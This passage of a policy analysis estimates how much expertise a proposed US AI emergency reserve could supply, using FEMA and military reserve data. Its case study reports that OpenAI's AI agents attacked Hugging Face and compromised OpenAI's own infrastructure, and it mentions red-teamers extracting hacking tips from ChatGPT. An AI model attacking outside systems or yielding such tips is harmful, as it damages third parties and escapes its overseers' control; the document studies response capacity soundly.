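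GAO reported in 2018 that 54 per cent of staff at the height of the October 2017 deployment did not hold FEMA's "Qualified" title for the role they were filling. The share may have fallen since. Reason's *38 Percent of FEMA Employees Aren't 'Qualified' for Their Jobs* cites a later Politico figure of up to 38 per cent, though that is a second-hand account of an internal analysis.

The "Qualified" title was a poor guide to whether staff could do their jobs. In all 14 GAO focus groups of FEMA staff that discussed the title, participants described "Qualified" colleagues who lacked the skills for their jobs. In ten, they described capable colleagues without the title. Managers at one field office had 20 qualified staff who could not do basic tasks, such as getting into the programme's information system. GAO cautions that the focus group findings can't be generalised to the whole workforce, but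 the complaints are consistent enough to take seriously.

This was partly because the people who certified skills had reasons to be generous. Reservists got a pay rise when they qualified, and managers had targets for the share of staff who were qualified. One supervisor admitted to approving a colleague on tasks she could not do well. The colleague was later the only person responsible for her function at a smaller disaster, and could not do the job.

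An AI reserve would find it harder than FEMA to judge whether its members are ready, because FEMA can watch its people work in dozens of real disasters a year. OPM could test members on past incidents, but the office that reports how many members are ready should not also decide who counts as ready. OPM should also record skills in detail. FEMA's title "Logistics Specialist" was so broad that managers had to ask arriving warehouse staff what they could do, and "machine learning engineer" would be at least as vague.

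### Volunteers from other agencies

When FEMA runs short of staff, the Secretary of Homeland Security can activate the Surge Capacity Force, a group of federal employees from other agencies who volunteer for up to 45 days. Their own agencies keep paying their salaries. They are supposed to be able to deploy within 48 hours of activation.

The Secretary of Homeland Security first activated the Surge Capacity Force after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when more than 1,100 employees from other parts of the department took part. In 2017 the force supplied 4,063 volunteers, of whom 2,740 came from eight parts of Homeland Security and 1,323 from 34 other federal agencies. These figures come from *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020), an audit by the department's inspector general. FEMA set aside $109 million for the programme in 2017, or about $27,000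 a volunteer, mostly for overtime and travel.

The force's two groups of volunteers allow a comparison between enrolling people in advance and finding them after activation. FEMA kept a list of volunteers inside Homeland Security and updated it every quarter. It had no list for the other agencies and no commitment from them to take part, and many of their officials had never heard of the force. After activation, those agencies had to find volunteers, and FEMA had to check the volunteers' backgrounds. To make up time, FEMA waived the training volunteers were supposed to complete before deploying.

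The 1,323 people who came had not enrolled beforehand, which is encouraging for a government that has to improvise. But they were already federal employees, with salaries, identity cards and bosses who answered to the same president. Outside AI experts would have none of these. The audit also does not give a turnout rate, because FEMA measured success only by whether it met its managers' requests and did not record how many people agencies had approached.

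The force has since shrunk. About 1,290 volunteers helped after hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, published in September 2025. FEMA expected 600 for 2025 and about 240 for 2026, or 6 per cent of the number who served in 2017. GAO links the decline to job cuts at the agencies that lend the volunteers. An AI reserve would also depend on companies it doesn't control. It would shrink if AI developers cut their safety teams or became less willing to lend staff, even if OPM changed nothing.

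FEMA's own staff has also shrunk. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) counted 4,321 departures in fiscal year 2025, about 17 per cent of the workforce. Between October 2025 and mid-May 2026 FEMA lost another 2,545 people and hired 134, under a hiring freeze that it partially lifted in May. GAO found that FEMA was already short of disaster staff in 2022, with 11,401 against a target of 17,670.

The share of FEMA's disaster staff available at the start of the hurricane season fell from 34 per cent in 2022 to 12 per cent in 2025. The lowest figure in GAO's monthly series is 4 per cent, in November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. That month the cadre that helps survivors apply for aid had nine people available out of 2,585. Most of the others were already at work, since FEMA was supporting 127 disasters and emergencies in the field. The cadre's total size was therefore a very poor guide to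 how many people an official could send the next morning.

### The pandemic and counting the same expert twice

Covid-19 showed that a high turnout rate doesn't always mean more staff overall. Most doctors and nurses in the military reserves and on federal disaster medical teams work in civilian hospitals when they aren't deployed. In a hurricane, government can take them from hospitals far from the storm. In the pandemic, many of their own hospitals needed them, so calling them up moved staff without adding any.

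Suppose all 100 nurses in a reserve report for duty, but 70 of them were already treating Covid patients. The country gains only 30 nurses for Covid wards. Moving the other 70 can still help while outbreaks are uneven, as in the spring of 2020, when New York was overwhelmed and many other states had few cases. That benefit disappears once most regions have full wards. Retired clinicians and those whose usual work has stopped add to the workforce at any stage.

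Disaster agencies have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. GAO found in 2025 that one of FEMA's regional offices sent 75 per cent of its employees to Virginia after Hurricane Helene, taking them off other disasters. The Environmental Protection Agency has no staff dedicated solely to natural disasters, so it sends the 210 to 260 coordinators who normally deal with oil and chemical spills, which creates a backlog in their usual work.

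Double counting would be worse in AI because the pool of experts is small and several organisations want the same people. One engineer might be on OPM's list, in a state cyber reserve, in the military reserves and on the roster of a testing firm that government keeps on retainer. If all four count her, officials will think they have four people. Her employer may also need her in an emergency, to check its own models for the same fault.

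The comparison with hospitals isn't exact, because patients mostly don't care who employs the nurse, while government needs AI experts who answer to it and can check what a developer says. Moving an expert into government may therefore help even if the total number working on the problem stays the same. But officials should weigh that gain against the work left undone, and plans should not present it as extra capacity.

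An AI reserve could mostly solve this problem at enrolment. It could go further than the exclusions in FEMA's manual and the Senate's cyber bill by asking members to list every other emergency role they hold, including any at their own company, and counting only the members on whom it has first claim. The academics and former employees with the fewest conflicts of interest would probably also pass this test.

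### What military reserves add

Military reserves are much larger, but their turnout rates would be a poor guide to how many AI experts would turn up, because reservists who ignore mobilisation orders can face a court martial. Their experience is more useful for showing what happens when a reserve is seldom called. The Commission on the National Guard and Reserves (2008), which Congress set up to review the part-time forces, distinguished the "strategic" reserve of the Cold War, which was held back for a major war and slow to mobilise, from the "operational" reserve that the armed forces had come to use regularly in Iraq and Afghanistan and at home. The commissioners wanted a force that was readily available but kept its capacity for a major war, and thought this would need reforms to training, funding and policies on families and employers.

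An AI reserve built only for rare emergencies would resemble the Cold War reserve, which strengthens the case for giving members some routine work. But the commission's evidence suggests that regular use puts more strain on employers.

*An Operational Reserve for New Domains* (Dalzell, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, examined how US Space Command, which runs military operations in space, gets help from reservists. The researchers reviewed the rules and interviewed officials, and found that the procedures for approving requests and activating people rested on outdated assumptions about conventional war. A command that wants a rare specialist for continuing work therefore has trouble fitting its request into the system. The researchers recommended that the Pentagon treat scarce skills as a valid reason to use reservists outside wartime, clarify and expand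 the legal powers for activating them, and ensure money is available when the need and the legal authority are in place.

The study is about process and gives no turnout rate. Its lesson for OPM is that a reserve with willing members can still go unused because there is no procedure for recognising the request. The June 2026 order did not set out that procedure.

In an earlier RAND study, *Manpower Alternatives to Enhance Total Force Capabilities* (2019), Dalzell, Dunigan and colleagues looked at hard-to-fill specialties, including cyber. They interviewed 36 people and closely studied six organisations' staffing models. They noted that people willing to serve the minimum of about 38 days a year are a different population from those willing to serve 180 days or more, and that the two groups need different policies. A long AI emergency might need months of work, and signing up the first group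 does not supply the second. The options the researchers considered included "telereserves", "reserves on demand" and "sponsored reserves", in which a contractor's employees are also reservists. Remote work would be especially attractive to AI experts, at least for unclassified tasks.

They also found that the military could still meet most requests for reservists, usually by pulling people from several units to fill one. A new AI reserve of a few hundred would have no other units to draw on.

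### A low and a high turnout rate

None of this evidence is about AI experts, so any turnout rate for them is a judgement. A reasonable high estimate is 60 per cent, based on FEMA's average acceptance rate of 62 per cent. FEMA's reservists had agreed to strict terms and knew the work. An AI reserve could plausibly match that rate if members' employers had consented, the law protected their jobs, and the emergency did not involve their own companies.

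The low estimate has to allow for members who are not free. FEMA asks only people its system shows as available, but an AI reserve that called everyone would also reach people who were ill, abroad or needed at work. FEMA's highest monthly availability in GAO's figures for January 2024 to August 2025 was 35 per cent. If 35 per cent of AI reservists were free and 52 to 62 per cent of those agreed to come, turnout would be 18 to 22 per cent, or about 20 per cent. The comparison is loose, because FEMA's unavailable staff were mostly at other disasters, while AI reservists would mostly be kept at work by employers dealing with the same event, but the effect on a call-up would be similar.

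Turnout could fall below 20 per cent if the register was out of date or the call was the second in a few months, as FEMA's experience with Hurricane Maria suggests. Turnout above 60 per cent seems much less likely unless members have a legal duty to report.

OPM could replace these guesses cheaply with an unannounced drill, asking every member to confirm within 24 hours that they and their employer could spare six weeks. The answers would probably be too optimistic, since agreeing in a drill doesn't commit anyone to serve, but the number of members who didn't reply would be a useful measure of how out of date the register was.

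## How much expertise a reserve could supply in an AI emergency

FEMA's record suggests that between 20 and 60 per cent of an AI reserve's members would report when called. How much they could do would depend on the job, and an AI emergency would involve at least four quite different ones.

| Task | Skills it needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Designing and running evaluations, machine learning experiments, knowledge of the field at risk (chemistry or hacking, for example) | Within days |
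| Reconstructing the incident | Reading long logs of a model's actions, digital forensics, knowledge of how developers train and run models | Days to weeks |
| Advising senior officials | Broad knowledge of AI, clear explanation, some knowledge of government's legal powers | Within hours |
| Protecting affected systems | Network security, incident response, knowledge of the systems themselves | Within hours, then for weeks |

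Hardly anyone could do all four well, and the mix of skills needed depends on the emergency. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that the government's definition of an AI incident separate attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures or misuse that put critical infrastructure at risk. If criminals used AI to attack hospitals, the response would mainly need network defenders, while a fault inside a model would mainly call for testers.

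### What each task demands

Testing can be quick if the tests already exist. The "red team" at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, attacks models to find their weaknesses. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

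Writing new tests takes much longer than running existing ones. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, is a small office in the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February 2025 it announced a partnership with the data company Scale AI. The first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measure how much a model helps with potentially dangerous work, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partners probably didn't work on it full time, so a team in a hurry could be faster. But newly arrived reservists would mostly be running tests that others had already written.

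People who can write such tests are scarce, and a reserve would compete for them with CAISSI, which recruits them under a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job notice published when it was called CAISI, lists duties that include designing evaluations, running experiments, building test software and briefing officials.

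Reconstructing an AI incident means working out what a model did, in what order and why. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wants companies to log misbehaviour by their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and to investigate the worst cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would have to trace the behaviour back to how the company trained the model. Few people outside the developers know enough to do that, and the developers' own staff aren't independent.

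Expert advice is useful only if it reaches the people making decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results apparently had little influence on officials. Raul Brens Jr. put the gap between the announcement of Mythos and a coordinated government response at roughly two months, in a set of expert reactions by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. More experts would probably not have shortened that delay much, because the government already employed people who understood the model.

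Protecting affected systems depends partly on legal powers. CISA can order civilian agencies to act against a threat within hours or days. In 2024, it gave them two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product, as Egan and colleagues describe. Reservists could help work out what such an order should cover, then help agencies carry it out.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

On 11 and 12 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI (2026) published a notice about the incident on 21 July. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, along with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Three people did the METR and Redwood review and spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

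The table shows those dates alongside the timelines of Nina, who had enrolled in a reserve, and Paul, who had not, assuming the government had called both on the day of OpenAI's notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 July | The attack | 10 to 9 days before |
| 21 July | OpenAI's notice, and the imagined call | 0 |
| 26 July | Nina could start useful work | 5 |
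| 29 July | The outside reviewers begin their first visit | 8 |
| 15 August | Paul could start unclassified work in a secret post | 25 |
| 16 August | The reviewers finish their last visit | 26 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the reviewers publish their reports | 36 |
| 28 August | Paul could start unclassified work in a top-secret post | 38 |

A reserve called on 21 July could not have protected Hugging Face from the attack, which had ended nine days earlier. Members could only have helped to look for other victims and close the gaps that the agents had used. With a reporting rule, the reserve would be called a little earlier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. But OpenAI's staff would still have had to recognise the attack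 before reporting it.

The government also needed advice too early for a reserve to supply it. On 22 July, the day after the notice, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, appeared before a House committee, where Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the incident. FedScoop covered the hearing in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Any expert who briefed Kratsios that morning had to be already on the payroll or willing to advise him by phone.

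Reservists could have joined the testing in time, though permanent staff had started earlier. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. From 26 July, reservists could have helped CAISI run more tests on OpenAI's models.

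A reserve would have made the most difference to the reconstruction. Nina could have started three days before the outside reviewers arrived, and there was plenty left to do because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week of the period OpenAI set for review, 26 June to 13 July. A government team could also have examined the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which were outside the review's scope. But it would have needed an invitation from OpenAI, as the reviewers had, or a legal right to enter. Without enrolment, the reserve would have been of little use even here, because Paul would have started work the day before the reviewers' last visit ended, or two days after they published.

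### Turning the proposals into labour

Sponsors usually describe a reserve by its yearly days of service or its budget. The figures below convert the American proposals into person-years, using 1,000 members only for comparison.

| Design | Calculation | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI's digital corps | 1,000 members × 38 days | About 146 person-years a year |
| House bill for a digital corps | 1,000 members × 30 days | About 115 person-years a year |
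| House bill, with all the money spent on one year's pay | 3,000 members × 30 days | About 345 person-years, once |
| CISA pilot, one full activation | 30 people × six months | 15 person-years |

The third row assumes that GSA spent all $30 million in the bill on pay, at the maximum of $10,000 per corps member. A real corps would be smaller.

The 500 or so engineers whom Tech Force had at work by November supply more labour in a year than any of these totals. The totals would also be hard to use in an emergency. If all 1,000 members of the NSCAI's corps worked their 38 days at once, they would finish in less than eight weeks, and not all 1,000 would be available.

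### Estimating ready capacity

How many of the people who report can be useful depends on their clearance, their skills and their conflicts of interest. Ready capacity is therefore:

Members × turnout × cleared × current skill × free of conflict

"Cleared" is the share who already have the vetting the task requires. "Current skill" is the share who could work on the newest models without retraining. "Free of conflict" is the share whom ethics lawyers would allow to do the work, with or without a waiver.

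Suppose a reserve has 1,000 members and 60 per cent (600) report. If 70 per cent of those have their clearance, 420 remain. If half of those have current skills, 210 remain, and if 40 per cent of those are free of conflict, 84 members are ready. Government would get about one member in twelve, even though none of the four shares is especially low.

If they stayed, those 84 people could supply about 30 person-years of work, since the 130-day limit would let members who had already served their 38 days each work 92 more. If their employers released them for only two weeks each and the emergency lasted six weeks, about 28 would be at work on an average day.

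The number of members can overstate how much expertise a reserve could supply, because agencies may not take everyone on a central list. The Presidential Management Fellows programme, a federal scheme for early-career staff, chose finalists centrally and left agencies to hire them. LawAI reports that in the ten years before the programme closed in 2025, on average half the finalists got no federal job, apparently in part because agencies had to pay an $8,000 fee for each hire. A reserve that charged agencies for its members, as the NSCAI wanted, could have the same problem.

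The result varies a good deal with the task. If the work were unclassified, the clearance step would mostly disappear and ready capacity would rise from 84 to 120. Government could make more use of unclassified work than it does. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and not all its roles need security vetting. If hospitals suffered a cyberattack in which few members' employers had a stake, the share of members free of conflicts of interest might be 90 per cent, and ready capacity would be 189.

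### A low and a high case

The evidence supports a very wide range for each share.

| Share | Low | Reason | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 0.2 | FEMA's availability and refusals combined | 0.6 | FEMA's average acceptance rate |
| Cleared | 0.5 | A reserve one year old, with clearances that take six months | 0.85 | Three-year terms, with top-secret clearances that take 148 days |
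| Current skill | 0.3 | Judgement: worse than FEMA's 46 per cent | 0.6 | FEMA's better, later figure |
| Free of conflict | 0.2 | Lawyers exclude all developers' staff, who are four members in five | 0.8 | Lawyers exclude only the staff of one developer in five |
| Ready, out of 1,000 | 6 | | 245 | |

The clearance figures are calculated from the pace of recruitment, the time clearance takes and the length of service. If OPM recruits evenly over a year and each clearance takes six months, half the members are still waiting when the year ends. Once the reserve is established, with members serving for three years and waiting 148 days for clearance, about one in seven is waiting at any time. Vetting can also back up. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*),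 and reservists could add to the queue.

The low figure for skill, 0.3, is the least certain. It is below the 46 per cent of deployed FEMA staff who held the "Qualified" title in October 2017, because AI skills probably go out of date faster than the skills of running a shelter or a warehouse. Brookie and colleagues note that developers released 18 frontier models in the eight months that an Atlantic Council commission spent on its AI strategy. But someone who last worked on such models two years ago may still be good at reading logs, so 0.3 could be too low for reconstruction.

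Neither total is a forecast, because all four shares are unlikely to land at the same end of their ranges. The comparison is more useful for showing where effort would help most. Starting from the high case of 245, a strict ruling on conflicts of interest alone would cut ready capacity to 61, low turnout to 82, poor skills to 122 and slow clearances to 144. OPM can probably reduce the loss from conflicts of interest most easily, by getting its written answer from the Office of Government Ethics and recruiting more people who don't work for developers.

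### Why multiplying can overstate the result

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if they are independent, meaning that members with current skills are as likely as other members to be free of conflicts of interest. In AI this is almost certainly false, because the people with the newest skills mostly work for frontier developers and own stock in them.

In the illustrative case, 420 people have reported and hold clearances. Half have current skills, and 40 per cent, or 168, are free of conflict. If only 20 per cent of the skilled half are free of conflict, against 60 per cent of the others, the total is still 168, but only 42 of them have current skills. Ready capacity is then half the 84 that the formula gave. If none of the 168 had current skills, it would be zero.

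Skilled people may also be less likely to turn up, which would lower the figure further, because their employers need them most when something has gone wrong with a model.

Some links between these factors would raise the estimate. A member who has been through a long clearance investigation has shown some commitment and is probably more likely to answer a call than one who filled in a web form. If all 600 people who reported had clearances, the product would be 120 instead of 84. This effect seems weaker than the link between skill and conflicts of interest, because commitment doesn't change who employs someone.

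OPM could avoid the error by measuring each share among the people who passed the previous step. Specifically, it should count how many of the reserve's most skilled members are free of conflicts of interest, which the average across the whole reserve does not show.

### The limit set by permanent staff

Reservists need someone to tell them what is already known, give them access to systems and check their results. Permanent staff would have to do this while handling the emergency, so a reserve can't usefully supply more people than those staff can supervise.

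UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Transformer puts its staff at more than three times that of CAISI, its American counterpart. That would mean CAISI has about 30 people, or perhaps 50 if the comparison includes UK AISI's non-technical teams. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

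If half of CAISI's 30 people could supervise and each could manage three newcomers, the centre could absorb 45 reservists. With 50 staff, it could absorb 75. Both numbers are below the 84 in the illustrative case and far below the 245 in the high case. On the same assumptions, UK AISI could take 150, so supervision would limit a British reserve of the same size much less.

The US may have room for fewer reservists since this autumn. CAISSI has lost staff and has no permanent leader, and in October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The three could be more useful there as advisers, but at the same ratio of three reservists per official, CAISSI would have room for nine fewer reservists.

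Enrolling more people would therefore do little for model testing. At the illustrative rate, about 540 members would be enough to fill 45 supervised places. Supervisors for network protection would mostly be at CISA, which has far more staff than CAISI but is well short of full staffing.

By arriving in teams, reservists could ease the limit on how many people permanent officials can absorb. The three METR and Redwood reviewers needed access, data and answers from OpenAI, but nobody had to teach them how to work together. If reservists trained in teams of five, as Michigan's volunteers do, one official might look after a whole team, and 15 officials could look after 75 people. But this would depend on the same members turning up together, and at 60 per cent turnout a team of five would usually arrive one or two short.

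### Whether AI tools let fewer experts do more

If AI systems can read logs and write test scripts, a few experts might do what once took dozens, and the size of a reserve would matter much less. The Hugging Face review is good evidence for part of this. Within about four weeks of their first visit, three people analysed and reported on an attack that had left a vast quantity of records. Their report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is nearly as much as CBO expected one CISA reservist to cost for a full year, including equipment.

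Wijk and colleagues say they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". AI agents speed up reading, but noticing when a summary is wrong still takes an expert with up-to-date skills, and such experts are in short supply. This autumn UK AISI released Transect, an open-source tool designed for a person to do the checking. It helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to look at closely and check their reading against the transcript.

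AI also seems weak at judging how serious something is. FedScoop reports that when Scale ran its chemistry questions on about 30 frontier models, the models' ratings of the risk's severity differed significantly from the experts'. An agency could reasonably use AI to sort a million log entries by topic, but it shouldn't yet rely on AI alone to pick out the dangerous ones.

AI tools probably change which reservists are most useful. They do much of the junior work, such as cleaning data, and make senior people who can catch the tools' mistakes more valuable, but those senior people are also the most likely to have conflicts of interest. If tools doubled everyone's output, the 84 people in the illustrative case would do the work of 168, but the six in the low case would do the work of only 12. Reservists would also still need security clearances and the authority to question a developer.

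Investigators face another problem if their AI tools come from the same company as the suspect model. They may not want to rely on a related model, which could share the fault, and the company could switch off its service during the emergency. A reserve should have accounts with more than one developer and some practice with freely available models that it can run on government computers.

### The case for permanent staff instead

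When an emergency starts, permanent testers already have accounts and clearances, and any conflicts of interest have been resolved. They also do useful work between emergencies. Because the American testing body can use only as many reservists as it can supervise, the argument for hiring permanent staff first is strong.

If a federal reserve cost about $5,000 a member each year to maintain, as the state reserves do, 1,000 members would cost $5 million, half of CAISSI's annual budget. CAISSI spends roughly $330,000 for each of its estimated 30 staff, so the same money might pay for 15 more people, all available on the first day of an emergency. At CISA, the government could add staff without recruiting. If the 250 people waiting for clearance all started work, they would supply 250 person-years a year, compared with 146 from a 1,000-member corps.

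Several people in Washington want a bigger permanent body. Egan and colleagues recommend making CAISSI the federal centre of technical AI expertise and funding it accordingly. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISSI $20 million a year, and he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

One argument for a reserve is that money alone won't produce the staff. Kratsios told the House committee that experts who can test models could easily earn more in private companies. He wants an organisation that can recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty", which is closer to a fellowship than to a civil service career. Taking such a job is also risky. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead the centre in 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. A reservist who fell out with officials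 would still have her old job.

Permanent teams also can't employ specialists in every field. An emergency might need someone who knows both chemical synthesis and model training, and few agencies could keep such a person busy all year. Permanent staff fall behind too, because much of the newest knowledge stays inside AI companies, though regular testing slows this.

Permanent staff and reservists make each other more useful. Obernolte's $20 million might be roughly enough to double CAISSI's estimated staff to 60. That would give it 30 supervisors, who could take on 90 newcomers, more than the 84 people in the illustrative case. With today's staff, nearly half of those 84 would have nobody to supervise them. So the next few million dollars would probably do more good than a reserve if they went to permanent testers and security clearances for the people CISA has already chosen. After that,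 the better purchase would be a reserve of a few hundred people, weighted towards specialists whom no agency can employ all year. Basic enrolment is cheap enough to start now, and it should start before an emergency because the short register and the security clearances for the best people on it take months.
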